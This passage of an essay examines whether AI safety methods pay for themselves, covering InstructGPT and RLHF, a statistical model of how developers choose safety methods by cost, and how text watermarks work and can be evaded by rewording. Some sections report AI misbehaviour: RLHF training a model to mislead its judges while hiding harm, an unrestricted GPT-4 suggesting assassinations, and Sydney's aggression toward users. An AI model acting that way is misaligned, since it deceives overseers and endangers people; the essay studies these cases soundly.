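InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request. The researchers found no improvement in bias.

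InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on standard benchmarks of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. To fix this, OpenAI also rewarded the model, during the third step, for continuing to predict ordinary text well. InstructGPT then overtook GPT-3 on the common-sense test but remained behind on the others. The contractors liked its responses about as much as before. Increasing the penalty β, a simpler fix, made the responses worse and never fully restored the lost performance.

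All this took little computing. Training GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of that amount. Leike's rough estimate of 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost is higher because it also includes researchers, contractors and software. In customers' judgment, this work improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger would have. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models.

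As of 2026, developers still use human preferences, but some have added constitutional AI and deliberative alignment. They also do large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The InstructGPT figures therefore show how one method first succeeded, but they are a poor guide to the cost of training a current model.

### Did RLHF help alignment?

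A profitable safety method can still be bad for safety, and some alignment researchers think this was true of RLHF. Christiano defended RLHF in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched. He had worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021.

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align advanced AI is for people to judge an AI system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they rate highly. Christiano always expected basic versions to run into trouble, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and a model might behave well until it could do something irreversible. Proposed remedies include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge claims too difficult to check alone. But debate also requires a model to learn from slow, expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most of the researchers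 Christiano spoke to thought this was impractical. RLHF was meant to show that this kind of training could work, so that people could move on to the harder problems.

That plan has had mixed success. RLHF became practical, and researchers could then study its failures in real systems instead of arguing about hypothetical ones. But most of the harder methods worked poorly with models of GPT-3's size. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to produce interesting results with Curie, a smaller relative of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He finds the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact to be that researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods better suited to small models.

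Critics' more serious complaint was that RLHF had sped up commercial AI. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have been about as successful if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He believed people were excited because anyone could easily talk to it and they hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

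The InstructGPT results give the critics some support. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparison, contractors preferred the finished model to one trained only with the first step, imitation, about 73% of the time. That is a clear difference, but it doesn't measure how much better the responses were or how many more customers they would attract. It may also exaggerate the benefit of RLHF, because OpenAI later found a stronger form of imitation, which trains a model on the responses that reviewers rated highest. Christiano considered the gap between that model and its RLHF successor modest.

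The two sides also disagreed about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was aggressive towards some users when it appeared in early 2023. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic thought Sydney showed that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. Others blamed careless training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. If they were right, Sydney's problems are not evidence that a commercial chatbot needs RLHF.

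The disagreement turned out to be narrower than it had seemed once the two sides put numbers on it. The critic was counting all investment in AI, which might be $200–500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that a lasting increase of that size might bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one or two weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the money would go to the companies most focused on building such systems and that ChatGPT might have made the race between them much worse. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks. All of these figures are guesses that nobody has a way to check.

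Christiano also argued that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became important to their products. If so, alignment researchers deserve less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for the method. If companies would have developed it a year later, alignment researchers gained only a year's head start on the problems that come after it. One critic concluded that the work must have been neutral at best. Christiano replied that most of what any research achieves is doing something earlier and in a cleaner way. The net effect then depends on whether alignment researchers used the extra time better than the companies did.

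Another objection is that RLHF hides failures. People reward answers that look good, so a model can learn to avoid behaviour that looks bad while still doing harm that nobody notices. A developer might see a polite, helpful model and stop looking for deeper problems. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF. They can also train a model using weak judges and then have better judges look for what the weak ones missed. RLHF makes such experiments easier, because a model has to be trained to win its judges' approval before anyone can study how it misleads them.

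Christiano also addressed the objection that RLHF creates a false sense of security. He doubted that leaving obvious problems in place would force developers to find deeper solutions, and thought they would more likely use some other quick fix or adopt RLHF later. This seems right about developers under commercial pressure, but it only addresses what they would do without RLHF. RLHF can still create a false sense of security. If managers judge a model's safety by how it behaves in ordinary conversation, RLHF will make every model look safer, including those with serious hidden faults.

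Christiano also conceded that if training AI on human judgements can't work for very capable systems, then getting the simple version to work was not a first step towards a solution, and most of the claimed benefits disappear. Christiano thinks the arguments that it can't work show that failure is plausible, but not that it is 90% likely, because they mostly apply to systems well beyond human ability. By the time such systems exist, the approach might have helped to solve the remaining problems.

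Christiano defended RLHF but rejected any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. In his view, new work on RLHF counts as progress on alignment only if it addresses an important failure. His examples include preventing failures that are too rare to appear in training, getting correct answers where people can't easily judge them, and finding cases where a model has information that it doesn't give its users. Making a chatbot's answers slightly more pleasant would not count, though it might be more profitable.

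### Helpfulness and harmlessness

RLHF can teach a model to be helpful, to avoid causing harm, or both. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that RLHF appears to have a negative tax only because developers use it for both at once, and training for helpfulness improves the product enough to justify the whole process. The commenter argued that if a developer told its raters to ignore harm and reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be more capable, since users often complain about refusals.

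AE Studio replied that RLHF inherently improves alignment and capabilities together. It pointed out that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its untuned base model, a difference that goes far beyond whether the model will use rude words. But this shows only that RLHF as a whole is worth having, and the reader had asked whether the part that prevents harm would be worth having on its own.

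A comparison with an untuned baseline can again hide the cost of harmlessness training. If helpfulness training gains the developer a net $50 million and harmlessness training costs a net $5 million, the two together gain $45 million, but the developer would gain another $5 million by leaving out the harmlessness training. Only a comparison with a model trained solely to be helpful would show this.

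The InstructGPT experiment can't settle this, because OpenAI had hardly begun to train for harmlessness. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when judging the finished models. The resulting model usually did as it was told, and when a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Its success with customers is good evidence that helpfulness training pays, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the cost of teaching a model to refuse.

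InstructGPT's success is still relevant to alignment. A model that follows instructions and makes up fewer facts is closer to doing what its users intend, which is part of what alignment means. Customers will pay for that part because they benefit from it. When a model refuses to help with a crime, it mostly benefits the potential victims, who aren't paying for the model. The bundling objection is therefore weak against the claim that some kind of alignment can have a negative tax, but much stronger against the claim that protecting third parties has one.

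Harmlessness training can still earn money. Brady describes how Nathan Labenz, a volunteer, tested a "purely helpful" version of GPT-4 before its release and found it "totally amoral". At one point it suggested targeted assassination to slow AI progress. Brady thinks releasing this version would have been a liability for OpenAI. If so, at least some harmlessness training paid for itself, because few customers need a model that suggests assassinations and many would avoid the company that sold it.

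How much safety training costs the developer probably depends on how far the training goes. Teaching a model not to propose assassinations interferes with very few legitimate requests, but teaching it to refuse every question about poisons would also turn away toxicologists, crime novelists and worried parents. A developer that cared only about profit would stop adding restrictions when the next one would lose more revenue from customers than it saved by preventing scandals. That point may come well before the model is safe enough for everyone else.

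RLHF is also not inherently a safety method. A company could use it to train a model that removes spam from a website or one that writes more believable spam, and only the instructions to the raters would differ. Two developers can both truthfully say they use RLHF even if one has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and the other has trained its model to satisfy every customer.

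## A statistical model of selection by cost

Arguments about cheap safety methods often conflate how much the methods cost, how much developers will pay, and whether the expensive ones protect people better. A small statistical model can separate these questions. The model is only an illustration with invented numbers, because nobody has measured the cost and benefit of every method the field has produced.

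### The adoption rule

Each safety method in the model has a safety benefit, b, and a net cost, c. The benefit is the number of serious incidents the method would prevent in a year if a developer used it. The net cost is in dollars a year, and is negative if the method saves more money than it costs. A developer adopts the method if c is below the developer's willingness to pay, τ (tau).

Economists call this a threshold model. *Adoption of Innovations* (Heiman, McWilliams and Zilberman, 2022) compares such models with imitation models, in which an innovation spreads mainly because people and firms hear about it from others. In a threshold model, each firm makes its own economic decision, and firms adopt at different times because their circumstances differ. AI developers surely imitate each other too, but a threshold model is the simplest way to express the claim that they choose by cost.

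Suppose the net costs of the methods the field produces follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an average of $5 million a year and a standard deviation of $4 million. About two thirds of methods then cost within $4 million of the average. A developer that will pay up to $1 million a year adopts only methods at least one standard deviation cheaper than average, which is about 16% of them. About 11% save more money than they cost, and the other 5% have a net cost between zero and $1 million.

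To work out how well those methods protect people, we also need to know how benefit and cost are related. Assume that b and c are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that average benefit changes with cost along a straight line. Then:

Mean benefit of adopted methods = μ_b − ρ × σ_b × φ(α) / Φ(α)

α = (τ − μ_c) / σ_c

- μ_b and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation of benefit across the field's output.
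- μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of net cost.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between benefit and net cost, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if more effective methods tend to cost more.
- α (alpha) is the distance from the average cost to the developer's willingness to pay, in standard deviations. Here it is (1 − 5) / 4 = −1.
- Φ(α) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below α, and so the share of methods that the developer adopts.
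- φ(α) is the height of that curve at α.

The adopted methods are on average φ(α)/Φ(α) standard deviations cheaper than the mean of all methods. Each standard deviation of cost corresponds on average to ρ standard deviations of benefit, so multiplying this ratio by ρ and σ_b gives the difference in mean benefit between the adopted methods and all methods.

Greene's *Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, gives this formula for incidental truncation, where selecting on one quantity shifts the average of another. Greene's example is a survey of incomes that includes only people with a net worth of at least $500,000. Wealthy people tend to earn more, so their average income is a poor guide to everyone else's. In the model of safety methods, developers select by cost, which can shift the average benefit of the methods they choose.

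### Are the expensive methods better?

Let the average method prevent two incidents a year (μ_b = 2), with a standard deviation of one (σ_b = 1). When α is −1, φ(α) is 0.242 and Φ(α) is 0.159, so their ratio is 1.53. If ρ is 0.5, the adopted methods prevent an average of 1.24 incidents a year, which is 0.76 fewer than the average for all methods in the field. The two averages are equal if ρ is zero, and the adopted methods prevent an average of 0.76 more incidents a year than the field if ρ is −0.5.

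Selection by cost therefore lowers the average benefit only if ρ is positive, and there are reasons to expect either sign. Having experts check every answer costs more than a keyword filter and probably catches more. But training a model to follow instructions accurately can both please customers and prevent accidents.

A positive ρ seems to occur with other technologies. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, Suri studied why many Kenyan farmers did not plant hybrid maize. Poor infrastructure made it expensive to obtain for the farmers with the highest estimated gross returns, so they did not use it, while another group with lower returns did. Judging hybrid maize only by the harvests of farmers who planted it would therefore have underestimated its potential elsewhere. However, Suri compares users of one technology, whereas the model compares many methods available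 to one developer, so the result is not evidence about the sign of ρ for AI safety.

### When research makes every method cheaper

Suppose researchers cut the cost of every method by $2 million, or half a standard deviation, without changing what any method does. The developer will still pay up to $1 million, so α rises from −1 to −0.5, and adoption rises from about 16% of methods to about 31%.

The table shows the effect for a field with 100 methods, on the assumption that their benefits simply add up.

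| Correlation between benefit and cost (ρ) | Mean benefit of adopted methods, before and after | Incidents prevented a year, before and after | Increase in incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24, 1.43 | 19.6, 44.1 | 2.25 times |
| 0 | 2.00, 2.00 | 31.7, 61.7 | 1.94 times |
| −0.5 | 2.76, 2.57 | 43.8, 79.3 | 1.81 times |

When ρ is 0.5, the total benefit of the methods in use grows faster than their number, because more expensive methods tend to be more effective. The newly adopted methods, which used to be too expensive, prevent an average of 1.63 incidents each, compared with 1.24 for the methods already in use.

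Those who want research to produce cheap methods can point out that the number of incidents prevented more than doubled, although nobody invented a more effective method or persuaded the developer to care more. Critics can reply that no method became more effective, so the rise in adoption doesn't mean researchers can do more than before. The adopted methods are also still worse than the field's average, and they provide only 22% of the benefit that all 100 methods could.

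Counting the adopted methods overstates how much protection they provide but understates its proportional growth. Someone who assumed these methods were typical of the field would estimate that they prevented about 32 incidents a year before the cut and 62 after it, when the actual figures are 20 and 44.

### Cheaper methods or more willing developers?

The developer could have reached the same position without any research. If costs stay the same but its willingness to pay rises from $1 million to $3 million, α again becomes −0.5, adoption again rises to 31%, and every figure in the table is the same.

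A complete list of the adopted methods' names would not show which change had happened, because both changes lead the developer to adopt the same methods. For example, a method that used to cost $2.5 million is now adopted either because its cost has fallen to $0.5 million or because the developer will now pay $3 million.

Economists have long known a version of this problem. Working pointed out in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* (1927) that a curve fitted to market data may describe demand or supply, depending on which varies more. If sales of wheat rise, farmers may have become more productive or customers may want more bread. The price helps to tell these apart, because it tends to fall in the first case and rise in the second.

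Cost data would help here too. Before either change, the average adopted method has a net cost of minus $1.1 million. If research then makes every method cheaper, the average falls to minus $1.6 million. If the developer instead becomes more willing to pay, the average rises to plus $0.4 million. An outsider who knew these figures could tell the two changes apart, but companies rarely publish them. Following the cost of one method over several years would be more practical. A fall would show that the method had become cheaper, though a developer could also have become more willing to pay over the same period.

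A biased sample can still be informative if we know enough about how it was selected. Greene takes a newspaper report that 2% of American households had incomes of at least $100,000, and that those households averaged $142,000. By assuming a typical shape for the distribution of incomes, Greene estimates a national average of $25,554, close to the official figure of about $25,000. The estimate requires the cutoff, the share of households above it and the shape of the distribution. For safety methods, outsiders don't know any of these three with confidence.

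*Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) developed a more general correction and applied it to women's work. Researchers can observe working hours only for women who have jobs, and those women may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their hours. The correction estimates how likely each person was to enter the sample and adjusts the results accordingly. To apply it to safety methods, researchers would need data on the methods developers rejected as well as those they adopted. Unlike labour economists, they can test a rejected method in a laboratory and measure its performance directly.

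### What happens if developers also value safety

The adoption rule so far does not depend on benefit. Real developers presumably give benefit some weight, if only because many of their staff care about safety.

This weakens the critics' case. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the developer still adopts 16% of methods, but counts one standard deviation of benefit as worth one standard deviation of cost. The adopted methods are now 0.76 standard deviations better than the field's average, rather than 0.76 worse as before. They would exactly match the average if the weight on benefit, relative to cost, equaled ρ, which is one half here. The adopted methods are worse than average only if effective methods tend to cost more and developers give safety too little weight to make up for it.

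Valuing benefit also makes ρ harder to infer from the methods in use. Suppose a field has 100 methods, half of them effective and half of them cheap, with cost and effectiveness unrelated. Each of the four combinations of cost and effectiveness then has 25 methods. A developer adopts every method except the costly, ineffective ones. Half of the 50 cheap methods it adopts are effective, compared with all 25 of the costly ones. Costly methods in use therefore look twice as likely to work as cheap ones, but only because the developer has rejected the costly methods that don't work.

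Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a prestigious school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population but have a strong negative correlation among the school's pupils, because a pupil admitted with poor exam results is probably good at sport.

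The effect can be large enough to mislead researchers working with real data. Griffith and colleagues describe a British study that used a mobile app to track COVID-19 symptoms. People taking ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report symptoms suggesting an infection. But when the researchers looked only at people who had been tested, the drugs appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that the two samples contained different kinds of people.

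Similar reversals can happen in the model of safety methods. Consider two fields in which developers adopt 16% of methods:

- In one, effective methods tend to cost more (ρ = 0.5), and developers look only at cost.
- In the other, effective methods tend to cost less (ρ = −0.5), and developers weigh cost and benefit equally.

Among the adopted methods alone, the correlation between cost and benefit would be about 0.25 in both fields. Selection has made a positive correlation look weaker in the first field and a negative correlation look positive in the second. Finding that the expensive safeguards in use work better than the cheap ones would therefore be poor evidence that safety is expensive.

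Berkson's effect depends on how developers combine cost and effectiveness when choosing methods. Suppose they are twice as likely to adopt a method if it is cheap and, separately, twice as likely if it is effective. In the field of 100 methods, they might adopt 80% of the cheap, effective ones, 40% of the cheap, ineffective ones, 40% of the costly, effective ones and 20% of the costly, ineffective ones. Two thirds of the cheap methods they adopt are then effective, as are two thirds of the costly ones, so no false relationship appears between cost and effectiveness.

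### Overlap, interaction and measurement

The most doubtful assumption in the table is that benefits add up, since two methods may prevent the same incidents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this can matter with a calculation about ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail under the same conditions, in which case nine of them add no protection. In the cost-cut example, if the 15 newly adopted methods prevent only incidents that the first 16 already prevent, adoption nearly doubles without any improvement in safety.

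The costs of different methods also interact. Customers might put up with one check that delays each reply by a second, but not with four. Two monitors that share software might cost less together than separately. Some methods are also hard to combine. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF fits easily with several other methods in today's usual training process, whereas debate assumes that a model learns its capabilities and its alignment together. A developer therefore has to choose a combination of methods, and the cost of adding one depends on which methods it already uses.

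Benefit is the hardest quantity to measure. Serious incidents are rare, and the catastrophes that most worry alignment researchers have not happened, so nobody can count how many a method prevents. A laboratory test can show that a monitor catches 90% of researchers' test attacks, but not how many real attacks there will be or whether they will resemble the test ones. Benefits may also vary much more between methods than a bell curve allows, and an average means little if only one method in 100 could prevent a catastrophe.

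The model leaves four questions that only evidence can answer:

1. Do developers really have a cutoff, so that cost decides which methods they adopt?
2. Has research lowered the cost of safety methods (μ_c)?
3. How high is developers' willingness to pay (τ), and do they ever accept substantial costs?
4. Do the cheap methods deal with the important problems, or do those need expensive ones (the sign of ρ)?

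## Whether cost decides which methods are used

If cost decides adoption, two companies with similar methods should choose differently when the method costs one of them more. Text watermarking is close to a test of this. By 2024, Google and OpenAI could both hide a statistical pattern in their chatbots' text that let a detector identify the text later. Google added its watermark to its chatbot, Gemini, but OpenAI did not release its own and only announced a watermark for ChatGPT in October 2026.

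A watermark might help people catch spam, cheating or propaganda, though it doesn't change a model's goals. It is a useful case because there are figures for the computing it uses, any loss in text quality and any loss of customers.

### How a watermark changes word choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would fit equally well. A watermark makes such choices using a number that depends on a secret key and the preceding words, instead of an ordinary random number. Anyone with the key can then check whether a text follows the resulting pattern.

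Google's method, SynthID-Text, runs a small tournament for each token. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it works:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a number called a seed.
2. It uses the seed to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. The scores look like coin tosses, but the same key and the same four tokens always produce the same ones.
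3. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random.
4. The winners meet in further rounds, each with a fresh set of scores, until one token is left. Three rounds need eight candidates. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and there is only one round. If "overcast" has the higher score, it wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance is 75%. If "grey" has the higher score, the chance of "overcast" is 25%, and if the scores are equal, it is 50%. The average over all possible scores is still 50%, so each word appears as often as it would without the watermark. But 62.5% of winning words have a score of 1, compared with 50% of words in text without a watermark.

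A detector averages the scores over a whole passage, so watermarks are harder to detect in short passages. In this example, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would catch a little over half of the watermarked passages with 100 such choices, and more than 99% of those with 400. Watermarks are also harder to detect in passages where the model has little freedom in choosing tokens. As Anthropic points out, only one token correctly follows "2 + 2 =", so the watermark can't influence that choice, and it can have little influence in most computer code.

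Dathathri and colleagues call a watermark non-distorting if, on average, it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. SynthID-Text also has a distorting mode, in which more than two candidates compete in each match. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%. Adding a third candidate makes the watermark easier to detect, because the winner then has a score of 1 in 62% of cases instead of 58%. But it also raises the frequency of "grey" from 20% to 22.4%. A developer can therefore get better detection by accepting slightly worse text.

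Even in the non-distorting mode, two answers to the same question tend to be more alike than they otherwise would be, because the same key and the same words lead to the same scores. Dathathri and colleagues could have prevented this with a stricter version, but it would have weakened detection and needed more computation.

### What Google measured

Google tested the non-distorting mode on Gemini users. It sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model but were well within the range expected by chance. In a smaller experiment, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, all generated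 by Gemma 7B, one of Google's smaller models. They showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

The watermark also added very little computing time. On the hardware the researchers used, Gemma 7B took 15.527 milliseconds to produce a token without the watermark and 15.615 with it, an increase of 0.57%. A 500-token answer that takes nearly eight seconds without the watermark would take 44 milliseconds longer with it. The extra work doesn't grow with the size of the model, so the percentage increase should be even smaller for larger models.

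Fitting the watermark into a commercial service took more research. Many services save time by having a small model predict the next few tokens and a large model check them. Dathathri and colleagues developed two ways to add a watermark during this process. One keeps the watermark as detectable as before but may slow the service down, while the other keeps the speed but may make the watermark harder to detect.

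Google had a more detectable watermark available for Gemini but chose the non-distorting mode, which its customers wouldn't notice, as a developer that selects by cost would. Google's researchers also explained earlier non-adoption this way. According to Dathathri and colleagues, strict requirements for quality, detectability and computing had kept text watermarks out of production. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that a sophisticated method is no use if it can't run at the scale on which people use AI.

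But the experiment measured only the watermark's effect on the answers. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, and a student could like an essay while hating the idea that a teacher might be able to tell an AI wrote it.

### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI asked its users about this, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in August 2024. The company had been discussing a watermark for ChatGPT's text for about two years and had had one ready for about a year, and releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to The Decoder (2024). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reports that the documents gave the tool's effectiveness as 99.9%.

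In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a *Journal* passage quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users, and almost 30% said they would use it less if it had a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal. The *Journal* reports that the question assumed a rival's product would not have one.

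The two results are compatible because most people benefit from being able to tell who used a chatbot, but ChatGPT's customers are the people who used it, and they are worse off when others can tell.

The 30% is a weak estimate of how much business OpenAI would have lost. People often don't do what they tell a survey they will do, and "less" could mean anything from asking one fewer question a week to closing an account. Assuming these were average users, total use would fall by about 3% if each cut their use by a tenth, and by 30% if they all left. OpenAI could have narrowed this range by watermarking some users' text and telling them about it, but there is no report that it did.

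OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. It acknowledged that users could defeat the watermark by having another AI model reword the text, although the watermark survived simple paraphrasing. Xu reported for BTW Media that OpenAI also worried about bad actors getting round the system and about the effect on non-native English speakers. Detectors that look for the typical style of AI writing may wrongly flag non-native speakers' work more often, but there is no particular reason to expect this from a watermark detector, which looks for a secret pattern. A watermark would still expose people who use ChatGPT to improve their English, which might harm some of them.

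These objections are reasonable, and TechSpot quotes OpenAI's statement that it was still considering the method while researching alternatives. But people could also remove a watermark from Gemini's text by rewording it, and Google went ahead. ChatGPT was OpenAI's main product, whereas Google also runs a search engine and might benefit from recognising AI text on the web, though this is only a guess at its motives. The two companies differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the survey decided the matter.

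### What changed in 2026

A change in the law is better evidence because it affected several companies at once. On 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act began to require AI providers to mark the content their systems generate, with a transition period for models already on the market.

Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would have a text watermark. On 14 August it explained how the watermark would work and said it was adding it to comply with the Act. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google had published and released as software in October 2024. For nearly two years, then, other developers could have used the method with almost no extra computation and no measurable loss of quality. Anthropic expects the watermark to cause no increase in the price of its models and to have a negligible effect on their speed. If those were the only drawbacks, it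 is hard to see why Anthropic would have waited for a law.

Developers may pass over a safety method that costs nothing if it also brings in no revenue. AE Studio predicted this problem, arguing that a developer who doesn't care about safety has no strong reason to adopt a method with zero alignment tax. A watermark, for example, mostly helps people other than the customer, and the engineers who add it could be working on something that sells.

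Some customers also dislike watermarks on principle. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objects to giving up even "an iota" of clarity or quality to hide clues about where a text came from. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* accuses AI companies of treating words as interchangeable. Neither article measures how many customers Anthropic lost, but both show that a watermark can damage a company's reputation even if no reader can see it.

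OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark called textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that over the following weeks, OpenAI would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex for users in the EU. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models could switch it on anywhere in the world, but it would be off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector.

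The companies' positions in late 2026 are therefore as follows.

| Company | Where it applies a text watermark | Reason given | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, since 2024 | Identifying AI text and limiting misuse | Its public detector, launched worldwide in October 2026, is for images and videos |
| Anthropic | Future Claude models, worldwide | The EU AI Act | A detection service for outside users is planned |
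| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for business customers elsewhere | The EU AI Act | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Romero (2026) describes Google's public detector in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*. Google has also signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, as Belfiore (2026) reported in July in *IA générative*.

Restricting access to detectors lowers the cost of watermarking to companies, because it makes watermarks less likely to drive users away. A student, for example, has little to fear from a watermark that no teacher can check. OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because the detector could miss watermarks or raise false alarms. That is a good reason, but the restriction also helps OpenAI keep its users.

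It is unclear how much of OpenAI's change of course was due to the law, because the technology may also have improved. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, and that models got similar benchmark scores with and without the watermark, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

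However, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo reports that, for writing about psychology, the detector recognised about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics. When 25% of the words were changed, detection fell to 17%. These rates are well below the 99.9% in the documents from 2023, although that figure means little without the passage length and false alarm rate.

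If the watermark's immaturity had been enough to stop OpenAI from releasing it, these results should have stopped the release in 2026 too. The worry about non-native English speakers should also have counted most heavily in the EU, where most people are not native speakers, yet OpenAI turned the watermark on by default there. OpenAI says a regional launch gives it room to learn from real use. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose the region with the law.

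Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide because it lacked a durable way to limit the watermark by region, and it is still considering other approaches. The worldwide use therefore may not show that Anthropic is more willing to accept higher costs.

The law could have encouraged watermarking in two ways. It made omitting a watermark more expensive, so companies would accept a higher cost to include one. It also required rivals to mark their text, which lowered the cost of watermarking because European users who disliked it had fewer alternatives. This second effect could have been large if OpenAI's survey question did suppose an unmarked rival. Either way, the companies changed their behaviour soon after their commercial incentives changed, while the method's known weaknesses remained. This is the strongest evidence in the watermarking case that cost had held adoption back.

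A text watermark's 0.57% slowdown is too small to explain why some developers were not using one by 2025. A list of costs therefore also has to include the effect on customers.

### A precedent from software security

Software security has a longer record of developers choosing between protections with known drawbacks. Programs written in C and C++ can accidentally write data outside the memory intended for it, and attackers use such errors to take control of computers. Researchers have invented many defences, most of which add checks that slow the program down.

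Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, compared these defences by how well they protected programs, how much they slowed programs down and whether they worked with existing software. They concluded that developers tend not to widely adopt defences with an overhead above roughly 10%. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%. The defences in general use, such as placing parts of a program at unpredictable addresses in memory, add very little overhead. The most complete protection the researchers examined more than doubled the average running time, and developers did not deploy it widely.

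The 10% figure is a rule of thumb. Szekeres and colleagues compared defences that had come into wide use with those that had not, and did not study individual companies' decisions. The two groups also differed in more than overhead, since some defences broke existing programs or would not work with software libraries that lacked the same protection.

The history of one defence supports the idea that its effect on speed influenced whether developers used it. To get the full benefit of unpredictable addresses on Linux, developers had to build the main program in a special way, which slowed it by about 10% on older 32-bit processors. Linux distributions mostly didn't build their programs this way. On 64-bit processors, the protection was essentially the same but the slowdown was much smaller, and Ubuntu and Debian made this build method the default in 2016 and 2017.

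Other protections against memory errors have become less burdensome since 2013. In 2024 Google reported that new checks in its standard C++ library stopped many out-of-bounds errors and slowed its services by an average of only 0.3%. In 2025 Apple introduced iPhones whose processors continuously help to detect memory errors. Developers have also moved some new code to languages such as Rust, which rule out most of these errors before the program runs. These languages have little effect on speed, but developers have to learn them and rewrite old code.

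The precedent makes selection by cost more plausible for AI, and Leike thought that a performance tax of the same size, 10%, might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But we shouldn't apply the 10% figure to AI directly. AI developers sell models that reason at length before answering, which takes many times more computation than a quick reply, because customers will pay for better answers. A 10% overhead is a problem when the customer gets nothing for it. And most developers did not use watermarks until the law required them, even though a watermark's overhead is far below 10%.

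### Other reasons for leaving a method unused

An expensive method may appear unused for reasons other than its cost. It may not work, may not be ready, or may solve a problem that developers don't have yet. Developers may also be using it without telling anyone. To show that cost is the reason, we would want to see adoption change when the cost changes but the method stays the same, as with the Linux defence. Most alignment methods have not had such a change, and the other explanations are hard to rule out.

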